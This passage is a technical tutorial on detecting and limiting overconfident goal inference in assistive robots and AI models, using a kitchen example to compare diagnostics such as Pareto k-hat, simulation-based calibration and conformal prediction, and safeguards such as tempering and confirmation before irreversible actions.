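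r^(−1/k)

A larger k makes rare, enormous ratios more likely, so the estimate may depend on draws that haven't occurred yet. The variance of the ratios is infinite when k is 0.5 or more, and their mean is also infinite when k is 1 or more. In simulations, Vehtari and colleagues got usable estimates for k up to about 0.7 by smoothing the largest ratios, and they recommend a warning above that.

The statistic works well when the fitted belief is too narrow. The earlier factorised fit, for example, treats two rewards with a correlation of ρ as independent. In the direction where the exact posterior is widest, its variance is 1 + |ρ|, while the fit's is 1 − ρ². For bell curves, k is 1 minus the ratio of the fitted variance to the exact variance, which here is |ρ|. The correlation for tea and soup on one tray was −0.9, so k is 0.9 and the warning goes off.

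The same statistic, k-hat, can show whether a calculation inside the likelihood was too crude. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) uses a fast equation solver to sample from the posterior, then reweights the samples with a more accurate solver and checks k-hat. An assistant could do this with a short and a long search for the user's plan. In the kitchen, the long search multiplies the hot-water bottle's weight by 30 and doesn't change the others, which raises its probability from 0.09 to the exact 0.74. The assistant has to run the long search only for goals that the first calculation sampled. The weights also serve as a warning, since 100 samples from the short-search posterior carry about as much information as 16 exact ones.

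*Pareto-k̂ as practical pre-asymptotic diagnostic of Monte Carlo estimates* (Vehtari, 2022) lists particle filtering among the uses of Pareto-k̂, but a small filter has too few weights to estimate it well. With ten particles, the tail contains only two weights. The method also pulls its estimate towards a default of 0.5, as if it had ten extra observations at that value, so the default would get five sixths of the weight in the reported figure.

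A large sample doesn't help if it misses a goal altogether, because k-hat uses only the ratios at the points the sampler visited. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) gives an example with two peaks in which the fit covers only one and k is 0, the value for a very well-behaved tail.

### Comparing independent runs

Running the calculation several times can expose a goal that only some runs found. With two independent ten-particle filters, there is a 48 per cent chance that only one includes the hot-water bottle as a possible goal, a 16 per cent chance that both do, and a 36 per cent chance that neither does. With five filters, the chance that all of them miss it falls to 8 per cent.

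A single filter with 50 particles has the same 8 per cent chance of missing the bottle, so splitting the particles into five groups doesn't make a miss more likely, and disagreement between the groups gives a warning. The assistant should then weight each filter's belief by the average likelihood of its particles. It shouldn't weight the five beliefs equally, because most of the filters will usually favour tea. If the filters haven't resampled, weighting by likelihood gives the same answer as one filter with all 50 particles.

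Statisticians compare Markov chains in a similar way with R-hat, which measures the variation between chains relative to the variation within them and should be close to 1. *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) ran five chains on a distribution with two peaks, starting them all at the same peak and moving them in small steps. Both versions of the statistic indicated convergence before any chain had found the other peak. With larger steps, the chains moved between the peaks and the statistic became a good guide to when to stop.

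R-hat can also miss a real disagreement between chains. The usual version compares the chains' averages, so it stays near 1 if one chain is far more spread out than the others around the same average. Ranking the values before comparing them fixes some of these cases. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022) gives an example that the ranked version also misses, and detects the disagreement by comparing the chains at every value instead of only on average.

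Agreement between runs is weak evidence if they can all miss the same thing. For example, five runs that get their goals from the same language model may all leave out the same goal. Xu instead uses a different method to look for what the sampler missed. This check searches for peaks of the target distribution from many random starting points, estimates how much probability each peak holds, and compares that with how often the sampler visits it. On three test distributions, the check took a few per cent of the computation used to train the sampler. The check classed its own answer as reliable in 16 of 60 trials, and 15 of those 16 answers were within 0.01 of the true value.

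In the remaining case, 32 searches had found only four of eight peaks, and the estimate was off by 0.29. Xu also proves that no method that examines finitely many points at limited precision can certify that nothing is missing. The method needs a continuous target with gradients, so it would suit reward functions better than a list of goals. A designer could apply the same principle to goals by drawing candidates from a second, unrelated proposal and scoring them against the user's actions.

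### Whether any known goal explains the user

The rationality parameter β can serve as a test if the assistant estimates it instead of fixing it. When a user's actions look inefficient for every goal the assistant is considering, the best-fitting β is low for all of them. Either the user is behaving almost at random or the right goal isn't among those goals.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that jointly estimates what a person wants and β, a measure of how well the preferences it considers explain the person's actions. In their example, a person pushes the robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's list of possible preferences doesn't include distance from the table. A robot with a fixed β would treat the push as evidence about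 the preferences on its list. A robot that also estimates β infers a low value, because none of those preferences explains the push well, and so learns little from it.

They tested the idea with people's demonstrations of arm movements and in a user study in which people physically corrected a robot arm with seven joints. They call the results promising but note that the tests covered only motion planning with a small number of possible preferences.

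Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, apply the same idea to a robot arm that a person steers. For each known goal, the robot computes

β = n / (2 × excess cost)

Here n is the number of control values observed so far. The excess cost is the cost of the user's path, completed optimally, minus the cost of the best path from the start. After 20 control values, an excess of 2 gives a β of 5, and an excess of 40 gives 0.25. The user's share of control is 1/β for the most likely goal, capped at 1, so the user would have a fifth of the control in the first case and all of it in the second.

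In the first tests, an expert steered a simulated robot arm by keyboard. In one task, the expert headed for a goal the robot didn't know. An existing method, which gives more help as the arm gets closer to the predicted goal, pulled the arm towards a known goal near the route, and the expert had to work against it. With the β method, confidence stayed low for both known goals and the expert kept full control. The same happened when the task was to pour from a cup, which the robot had never learned. After the robot learned the new tasks from demonstrations, β rose for them and the robot began to help.

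Another comparison shows why the goal posterior can't reveal this failure. On the best route to the unknown goal, the probability of one known goal quickly rose to 1 because it explained the route less badly than the other known goal. A robot that shared control according to this probability would have taken over completely. Normalising the probabilities removes the information about how badly both goals fit, which β retains.

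In a later study with non-experts, Zurek and colleagues measured how far the robot arm strayed from the intended path, how smoothly it moved and how much effort the person made. They report that their method did significantly better than earlier ones when the robot didn't know the task, and still performed well when the robot knew it.

A low β can have several causes. The particle filter may have dropped the right goal, the designer may never have listed it, or the path optimiser may have missed the best way to finish and so overestimated the excess cost. The assistant can check for approximation error by repeating the calculation with every goal restored and a longer search. If the fit improves, approximation error was the problem. Otherwise, the user model or the goal list is probably wrong, or the user is clumsy.

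The signal can also fail to appear. Bobu and colleagues warn that when a known preference explains the user's behavior fairly well, the robot may mistake a missing preference for slight noise. In the kitchen, the three actions together are 64 times as likely from a user who wants tea as from one who picks at random among 20 actions, so an estimate of β based on the whole task would remain high. An estimate based only on recent actions would drop at the cupboard, but it would also drop whenever the user did something odd but harmless.

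### Simulated users with known goals

Before deployment, a designer can create users whose goals are known and check whether the assistant's beliefs about them are right. Simulation-based calibration, which Talts, Betancourt and colleagues set out in 2018, does this in four steps:

1. Draw a goal or reward function from the prior.
2. Simulate a user who has it, using the assistant's own user model.
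3. Run the assistant's inference on the simulated actions and take L samples from the resulting belief.
4. Record the rank of the true value among the samples, from 0 to L.

Given the actions, the true value is a draw from the exact posterior. If the inference is exact, the L samples come from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. Over many simulated users, the histogram of ranks should be flat.

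A U-shaped histogram means the true value falls at the edges of the samples too often, so the belief is too narrow. For the fit that treats two rewards with a correlation of 0.9 as independent, the two outermost tenths of the histogram would hold 58 per cent of the cases and the middle two tenths 9 per cent, when each pair should hold 20 per cent. A hump in the middle means the belief is too wide, and a slope means it is too high or too low on average.

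Goals such as tea and soup have no natural order, and many samples will match the true goal exactly. The designer can put the goals in any fixed order and choose the rank at random from the tied positions. Suppose the order is tea, coffee, soup and hot-water bottle, there are 19 samples, and the assistant's proposal always leaves out the bottle. Its belief is still correct for the 95 per cent of users who want something else, so their ranks are spread evenly. The 5 per cent who want the bottle all get the top rank. That rank therefore gets 9.75 per cent of users instead of 5, which stands out with 1,000 simulated users but not with 100. If the bottle were in the middle of the order, its users would be scattered over several ranks, so the designer should repeat the test with each goal at the end.

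*Yes, but Did It Work?* recommends this type of calibration test alongside k-hat, partly because it can detect a peak that the fit missed. The test draws its true values from the prior, so some of them fall in regions the fit doesn't cover.

An assistant that ignores the user and always returns the prior passes the test, because its samples and the true goal come from the same distribution, which makes the rank histogram flat. For example, it would give tea a probability of 0.45 every time, and 45 per cent of the simulated users would want tea. One remedy is to rank something that depends on the actions, such as their likelihood under each goal. The true goal will usually explain the actions better than goals drawn from the prior, so this assistant's ranks would cluster at one end.

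Another remedy is to score the beliefs instead of ranking them. A strictly proper scoring rule gives the best average score only to the exact posterior. Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that computing such a score requires only simulated true states, not the exact posterior. For users who perform all three kitchen actions, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.39 for the exact posterior, 1.06 for the prior and 1.38 for the filter that missed the bottle, so the filter does worse than an assistant that ignored the user's actions.

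Averages over all simulated users can hide a failure in an unusual situation. Only 16 in 1,000 simulated users would fill the kettle, open the bedroom cupboard and walk past the coffee jar. In 2025, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues proposed a version of the test that concentrates on the situation at hand. It draws the true values from the posterior given the real observations, simulates further observations, and checks the belief based on the real and simulated observations together. This version can miss a lost goal, because the inference method being tested normally supplies the starting posterior. If a filter has dropped the hot-water bottle, none of the simulated users will want one, and the filter will pass. The original version avoids this problem because it starts from the prior.

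### Measuring the distance to the exact posterior

On a small enough problem, the designer can list every goal and compute the exact posterior. In the kitchen example, comparing the filter without the bottle with this posterior shows that the filter has put 0.74 of its probability in the wrong place. When the designer can't list every goal, a very large run can replace the exact answer. Bach and colleagues used a filter with a million particles as the reference for a one-dimensional problem with two peaks. Filters they had trained with a scoring rule followed both peaks with as few as ten particles, while four standard methods with 300 or more did not.

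An approximation can look more accurate on a small test problem than it would on the full one, though. Ten particles cover four equally likely goals quite well but would miss most of a thousand. The designer should therefore keep the rare goals when shrinking the problem, since those are the ones a filter loses.

Bidirectional Monte Carlo can handle large problems, but it requires simulated users. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams introduced it in 2015 to estimate the sum in Bayes' rule, which is 0.01611 in the kitchen example. An ordinary run estimates this sum from ten goals drawn from the prior. The logarithm of the estimate is too low on average, because most runs don't draw the bottle. A reverse run uses the simulated user's true goal as one of the ten and draws the other nine. The logarithm of this estimate is too high on average, so the logarithm of the true sum lies between the two averages.

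With ten particles, the logarithm of the sum is −4.13, the forward runs average −4.66 and the reverse runs average −3.67. The gap between these averages, 0.99, is an upper bound on the error of the filter's output, measured as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions between that output and the exact posterior. The actual error here is 0.66. With 100 particles, the gap shrinks to about 0.10. If the proposal can never draw the bottle, the gap is infinite, because reverse runs often start from a goal that forward runs cannot reach.

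Estimating the sum from one direction gives less information. Xu proves that a sampler's average weight falls short of the true sum by exactly the share of probability in the regions it never visits. In the kitchen example, a proposal without the bottle gives 0.00411, which is 26 per cent of the true sum, so the missed regions hold the other 74 per cent. But if the sampler visits every region but in the wrong proportions, the average weight is still correct. In Xu's tests, comparing sums sometimes revealed no error when 64 per cent of the probability was in the wrong place. Effective sample size is sensitive to wrong proportions but not to missing regions.

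The auxiliary inference divergence estimator (AIDE), which Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka published in 2017, compares two inference algorithms directly. The designer picks a slow, trusted algorithm as the reference and runs it and the algorithm being tested on the same actions. AIDE then estimates how likely each algorithm was to produce each result. This is hard for a particle filter because many different sets of particles can lead to the same goal, so AIDE samples sets that could have produced it. It combines the estimates into the same two-way divergence. The result is too high on average but gets closer to the true value with more sampling.

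AIDE works with a real user's actions as well as simulated ones. But its result depends on the quality of the reference algorithm. If the reference and the algorithm being tested both omit the hot-water bottle, the tested algorithm could get a perfect score. AIDE also measures the distribution of results over many runs, so a filter whose errors cancel out between runs would look better than it is for any one user.

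### What each test can detect

| Test | Missing goal | Wrong weights on listed goals | Wrong user model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | No | Sometimes | No |
| Predictive probability, rank test | Weakly, over many actions or users | Weakly | Yes, with enough data |
| Pareto k-hat | No | Yes, with enough samples | No |
| Independent runs | If at least one run finds it | If the runs differ | No |
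| Estimated β | If no listed goal fits well | Rarely | If no listed goal fits well |
| Simulation-based calibration | If the prior includes it | Yes | No |
| Bidirectional Monte Carlo | If the prior includes it | Yes | No |
| AIDE | If the reference finds it | Yes | No |
| Exact enumeration | If the full list includes it | Yes | No |

The tests with simulated users can't detect a wrong user model because the simulated users follow that model. If the assistant's user model leaves out the fact that some people keep their tea in the bedroom, the assistant would still pass simulation-based calibration with exact inference.

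Comparing the assistant's predictions with real behaviour quickly reveals this mistake. The assistant expects about 6 in 100 users who fill the kettle to open the bedroom cupboard, but about 33 in 100 people with that habit would. The predictive check shows that something is wrong, but not which assumption is responsible. To find out how often the assistant's confident guesses are right, the designer has to record what real users wanted.

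## Safeguards that limit the damage

Some safeguards work even when the designer does not know why an assistant is overconfident. They can give the evidence less weight, keep the probability of every goal above zero, use past results to correct the assistant's stated confidence, or restrict what it does on its own. All of them have the most difficulty when the assistant gives the user's real goal a probability of zero, as the particle filter does when it misses the hot-water bottle.

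### Giving the evidence less weight

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P_η(g | a) ∝ P(g) × P(a | g)^η

An exponent of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and an exponent of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Statisticians use tempering mainly to guard against wrong models. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted curves to simulated data in which about half the points had no noise, while their model assumed the same noise everywhere. As the data grew, ordinary Bayesian inference favoured increasingly complex curves, although the best available curve was simple. In an example with 100 points, an exponent of about 0.4 fixed the problem. They add that whether this happens with real data needs further study.

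An assistant that cuts its plan search short also has wrong likelihoods, so tempering should limit the damage there too. Tempering multiplies the log odds from the evidence by η. In the earlier example, a cost error that added 0.5 to the log odds at every step produced a false certainty of 0.993 after ten steps. Setting η to 0.5 lowers that certainty to 0.92. But the error keeps growing, and the certainty reaches 0.993 after 20 steps.

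Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, avoid this by shrinking the exponent as the number of observations n grows:

η = 1 / (1 + n/α)

The n observations then count as n / (1 + n/α), which is always less than α. With α at 5, the ten steps count as 3.3 and the false certainty is 0.84. However long the task lasts, the false certainty stays below 0.93. The formula comes from assuming that the data only approximately match the model. In one of Miller and Dunson's examples, small recording errors make a fair coin appear to land heads 51 per cent of the time. Given enough tosses, ordinary inference rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The tempered version, set to tolerate errors of about 2 percentage points, keeps favouring that hypothesis, but still rejects it when the rate of heads is 56 per cent.

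The table shows the effect of a fixed exponent in the kitchen example, first with all four goals and then with the filter that left out the hot-water bottle.

| Exponent | Tea, all goals | Hot-water bottle, all goals | Tea, bottle missed | Hot-water bottle, bottle missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0 |

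Tempering cannot restore the lost goal, because the filter has no particles for that goal to reweight. It still helps the user, because an exponent of 0.5 lowers the probability of tea below the 0.85 that the assistant needs to act without asking, so the assistant asks. If every particle represented tea, its probability would remain 1 at any exponent.

Tempering discards good evidence when the user model is right. In that case, 0.74 is the correct probability for the hot-water bottle, and an exponent of 0.5 wrongly makes tea the favourite. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that their method is sometimes less certain than one would like, for instance when the model is less wrong than expected. But the exact posterior is the right standard only if the user model is correct. For the user who keeps tea in the bedroom, the correct probability of tea is 0.88, so the tempered figure of 0.50 is closer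 than the exact posterior's 0.22. With tempering, the assistant asks the user in both cases, so the drawback is mostly extra questions.

Choosing the exponent is harder than applying it. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) describe how to choose it in practice as an open question. They tried five common methods on simulated regressions. When the model was wrong, one form of cross-validation pushed the exponent towards zero as the amount of data grew. Some methods also had a fixed chance of choosing an infinite exponent, which puts all the belief on the single best-fitting value and creates the false certainty that tempering is meant to prevent.

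Checking predictions may not show which exponent to use either. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) explains that with a lot of data the predictions barely depend on the exponent. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in some simple Gaussian models one such check gives the same result for every exponent. A more direct option for an assistant's designer is to collect records of users whose goals are known and pick the exponent that makes the assistant's confidence match how often it is right.

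### Letting the goal change

An assistant can also assume that the user might change their mind at any moment, so every goal it is considering keeps some probability, whatever the evidence so far.

Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, use this in a system where a person steers a robot arm with handheld controllers and the robot helps. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, scores five possible instructions, such as putting a block in a bin. The system assumes that the person keeps the same intention with probability 0.90 between updates and switches to each of the other four with probability 0.025. Before it uses the next observation, it therefore changes each probability p to

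0.90p + 0.025(1 − p)

An instruction with a probability of zero comes back at 0.025, and one with a probability of 1 drops to 0.90.

The system needs a few observations to recover. Suppose it is certain of the wrong instruction, and each new observation is three times as likely under the right instruction as under any other. The probability it assigns to the right instruction rises to 0.07, then 0.22, then 0.46, and the right instruction becomes the most probable at the third observation. A system that considered only the latest observation would switch immediately. An ordinary Bayesian filter would never switch if it started by giving the right instruction zero probability.

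The delay is partly intended, because it stops the robot from reacting to every brief change in the model's predictions. Filtering reduced wrong switches from 3.84 to 1.05 per cent and left accuracy almost unchanged at 79 per cent. But it also made the system overconfident, raising the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 7.6 to 17.3 per cent. This is probably because the filter counts each image as new evidence, even though successive images show nearly the same scene. Allowing for a switch keeps the filter from becoming absolutely certain, but it does not make the probabilities accurate. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can also delay the response to a real change of mind, but do not measure the delay.

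In the kitchen example, suppose the assistant has stopped considering the hot-water bottle as a possible goal by the time the user fills the kettle, but allows a 0.025 chance of a switch to each other goal between actions. The hot-water bottle then returns with a probability of 0.025, which rises to 0.43 when the user opens the bedroom cupboard and ends at 0.51. The assistant would ask the user about the goal, and the right one would be among those it was considering when the user answered.

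This calculation tracks all four probabilities directly. If ten particles switch goals at random instead, the chance that at least one switches to the hot-water bottle goal in time for the cupboard is only 22 per cent. To guarantee each goal a minimum probability, the assistant must therefore track the goals individually, which it can do only when the list is short.

Allowing for switches in the user's goal also makes old evidence count for less, even if the goal never changes. In the robot arm system, ten uninformative observations would reduce a justified certainty to a probability of 0.41.

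Programs that track a robot's position on a map add a few particles at random places, in case someone has picked the robot up and moved it. An assistant could add random goals in the same way. It would need 14 draws for an even chance of getting the hot-water bottle if it drew from the prior, but only three if it drew the four goals with equal probability. Unlike rejuvenation, this random injection does not check new goals against the user's past actions. Neither random injection nor a chance of switching can produce a goal that is not on the designer's list.

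### Correcting the stated confidence

If an assistant is right only 60 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence, the designer can have it report 60 per cent instead. This is called post-hoc calibration, and it requires a set of cases in which the right answer is known.

Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, tested it for a device that steadies the movements of people with tremor or ataxia, a disorder of coordination. The device has to predict the user's next action, such as reaching, pouring or cutting, and decide whether to help. They used EGTEA Gaze+, which contains recordings of 32 people in kitchens, filmed from their own viewpoint with eye tracking. A small neural network predicted each action from two seconds of data ending half a second before the action began, choosing among 20 common verbs and "other".

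The network was right 40 per cent of the time and badly overconfident. The table compares three corrections for this overconfidence. Temperature scaling divides the network's scores by a constant, Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the top score, and isotonic regression fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls as the network's confidence rises.

| Correction | Accuracy | Calibration error |
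|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 0.403 |
| Temperature scaling | 40.2% | 0.071 |
| Platt scaling | 40.4% | 0.085 |
| Isotonic regression | 39.9% | 0.039 |

The corrections barely change accuracy because they adjust the network's confidence without changing which action it ranks highest. Temperature scaling is similar to tempering, but it flattens the prior as well as the evidence, so it never changes the ranking of the goals.

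The device helps only if the corrected confidence is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise follows the user's movement without assisting. If the confidence above the threshold is never off by more than ε, the device is right at least a fraction τ − ε of the time when it helps. This bound depends on the largest error above the threshold, so the average errors in the table are not enough to compute it.

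Gaus and colleagues then replayed the recordings as if the device were running. With temperature scaling and a threshold of 0.5, the share of correct actions rose from 0.62 to 0.80, while the device acted during less than half of the recorded time. They describe this as a 47 per cent improvement, which matches the fall in errors from 38 to 20 in 100. The share of correct actions rose by 29 per cent.

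Some of the gain comes from acting less often. A higher threshold would also achieve this, but with the uncorrected scores, changing the threshold made little difference until it was extreme. The replay also used the validation recordings on which the researchers had fitted the correction, so the gain may be smaller for new users. No one wore the device, and the people in the recordings moved smoothly, unlike the patients it is meant for.

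When a filter has lost a goal, isotonic regression can correct its confidence, but temperature scaling cannot. Temperature scaling leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged, so it doesn't help if the filter's particles all represent tea. With isotonic regression, if past records show that the filter is right 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is 1, the corrected confidence is 0.80 and the assistant asks the user what they want.

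However, the correction is an average over all the cases with the same stated confidence. Suppose an assistant is 90 per cent sure that each of 1,000 users wants tea, and 50 of them have opened the bedroom cupboard. If it is right about 92 per cent of the others but only 22 per cent of these 50, it is right 88.5 per cent of the time overall. Calibration lowers its confidence to that figure, which is still high enough for it to make tea without asking. The designer could calibrate separately for users who do something unusual, but would need enough records of them.

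### Guaranteed sets of options

Conformal prediction gives the assistant a set of options instead of a single guess, and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a robot planner called KnowNo. If the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which one to use.

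KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps for a robot and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score. The designers set the cutoff for ruling out an option using a calibration set of scenarios with known answers. For each scenario, they compute an error, which is one minus the score of the right option. With 400 scenarios and a target of 85 per cent, the basic method takes the 341st smallest error as its limit. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option for which one minus the score is within that limit. If only one option is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks for help.

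The guarantee depends on the new scenario coming from the same source as the other 400. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 401, so the probability that it falls within the limit is at least 341/401, or just over 85 per cent. The guarantee holds even if the language model's scores are badly calibrated. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, it was biased towards the last two options, but the system still met its target by asking for help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for a better model.

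In a sorting task with a real robot arm, the target success rate was 75 per cent. KnowNo planned correctly in 76 per cent of trials and needed help at 58 per cent of steps. A simpler method, adjusted to reach the same success rate, needed help at 72 per cent of steps. A robot that never asked for help planned correctly in 41 per cent of trials. Across the experiments, KnowNo reduced the help needed by 10 to 24 per cent. These figures depend on the person always giving the right answer.

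### When the guarantee fails to protect the user

The guarantee holds on average across scenarios, so the assistant can still fail consistently in some of them. A ten-particle filter in the kitchen fails to draw the user's real goal about 6.5 per cent of the time across all four goals. With a 90 per cent target, these cases fit within the 10 per cent of failures allowed, so the assistant can meet its target while getting nearly all of them wrong. With a 95 per cent target, there are too many of these cases, and the limit has to include goals with a probability of zero. Every goal then stays in the set and the assistant always asks. Ren and colleagues saw a similar problem when they estimated confidence from 20 differently worded prompts. The model sometimes never chose the right option, which then scored zero, and beyond some point asking for more help did not improve the results.

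The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could be shuffled without changing their joint probabilities. A household that keeps tea in the bedroom violates this if the designer calibrated the assistant in ordinary households. The assistant's own help can also violate it by changing how people behave. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that people walk differently when a robot changes its plan, so sets calibrated in advance lose their guarantee. Its method recalculates the sets by simulating how people would respond to each new plan, so the sets depend on a model of human behaviour.

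KnowNo's fifth option serves the same purpose as the "other" hypothesis, but calibration gives it a firmer basis. If the right answer is often missing from the list and the language model scores the fifth option too low, calibration loosens the limit until the set includes that option often enough. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for open-ended answers, where no list can be complete. Its method samples answers from a language model and can add a label, "Everything Else", to cover any answer it has not sampled. A set with this label always includes the right answer but gives the user little information, so the method is designed to use the label as rarely as possible.

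Noorani and colleagues decide when it is needed by estimating the probability of the answers not yet sampled, using a method based on the Good–Turing estimator. In its simplest form, the estimate is the share of draws whose answer appeared only once. It is unreliable for small samples. If the kitchen assistant draws five teas, three coffees and two soups, no answer appears only once, so the estimate is zero even though the hot-water bottle is missing from the sample. This makes the calibration step essential, because it compares the samples with what people really wanted.

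*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) tries to reduce the number of questions by training a small language model to produce smaller sets, in a grid world with six possible actions. Before training, the model was so confidently wrong that the robot needed help at every step. With a target of 95 per cent, the robot needed help at 12.7 per cent of steps after ordinary training and 9.7 per cent after training that penalised large sets. The method still met its target in 80 missions with unfamiliar objects, which is encouraging because the guarantee does not cover such a change. But the robot chose from a fixed list of actions with no "not listed" option, so the experiment does not test what happens when the right answer is missing.

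*CovNav* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when a navigating robot should stop relying on quick answers from a language model and reason for longer. An assistant could add particles or extend its plan search when several goals remain in the prediction set. The user would then have to answer fewer questions, but if the filter has converged on one wrong goal, the set may contain only that goal, and the extra computation would never start.

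### Planning for the worst

A cautious assistant can give more weight to bad outcomes than to good ones. For example, it can judge each action by its average result in the worst tenth of cases. The filter that missed the hot-water bottle gives tea a 12 per cent chance of being wrong, so the worst tenth of cases are all mistakes and making tea is worth −10. Asking is worth 7 whatever the user wants, so the assistant asks.

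This works because the filter still gives some probability to goals other than tea. If every particle is on tea, even the worst tenth of cases has a value of 10 and the assistant goes ahead. More caution does not help, because the assistant can only consider harm to goals still in its belief. Suppose it is tidying the kitchen and finds an old hot-water bottle. Throwing it away does no harm to anyone who wants tea, coffee or soup, so even a rule based only on the worst possible case would allow it.

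### Limits that do not depend on the belief

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) gives a robot more control as it becomes more certain of what the operator wants, measured by the entropy of its belief. When the belief has collapsed onto a single goal, the entropy is zero, so a rule based on entropy alone would give the robot the most control even if that goal is wrong.

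Du and colleagues add two checks. The robot's share of control also depends on how consistently it can plan the task, and that share falls when the person and the robot push in different directions. In a study with 12 people, participants completed 92 per cent of tasks with the system and 83 per cent without help. Removing the planning check but keeping the disagreement check cut the success rate to 44 per cent.

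The check for disagreement is useful in principle because it does not depend on the robot having the right goal, but it is weak at the settings used. When the robot is certain of the goal and of its own ability, its share of control falls only from 95 per cent when the person agrees with it to 88 per cent when the person pushes in exactly the opposite direction. The penalty for disagreement would have to more than triple to give the person most of the control.

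A stricter rule is to let the assistant take reversible actions on its own but require confirmation for anything it can't undo. The kitchen assistant could switch on the kettle without asking, since the user can switch it off. It would have to ask before throwing anything away, even if it gave its best guess a probability of 1.

Compulsory confirmation is often worthwhile. In the earlier example, where a mistake carries a loss of 90 and the threshold is 0.97, confirmation is worthwhile if the assistant is wrong in more than 3 per cent of the cases where it is confident. The designer can estimate that rate from past results without relying on the assistant's belief, though the estimate would have to include rare cases. People who have to confirm too many things may start agreeing without thinking, so it is better to require confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo.

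Some systems already ask for confirmation more widely. Du and colleagues mention Casper, which uses a vision-language model to suggest what a robot arm should do next and waits for the user to approve.

A designer who scores an assistant on how few questions it asks may end up discouraging confirmation. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, describe a household robot that decides at each step whether to ask or act. In simulated homes, asking improved the robot's accuracy compared with always acting on its best guess. Their measure of usefulness is

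accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that never asks and is right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.60, while one that confirms every step and is always right scores 0.50. The measure treats all mistakes alike, so a question that prevents permanent damage earns no extra credit. The robot can also ask only a limited number of questions and must act once it has used them up. A designer who adds compulsory confirmation to such a system should leave those questions out of both the limit and the score.

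Asking the user to confirm an action does not correct the belief behind a wrong one. If the user refuses, the assistant still has to redo its calculation from the record, adding any goal the user has named to the list of goals it considers.
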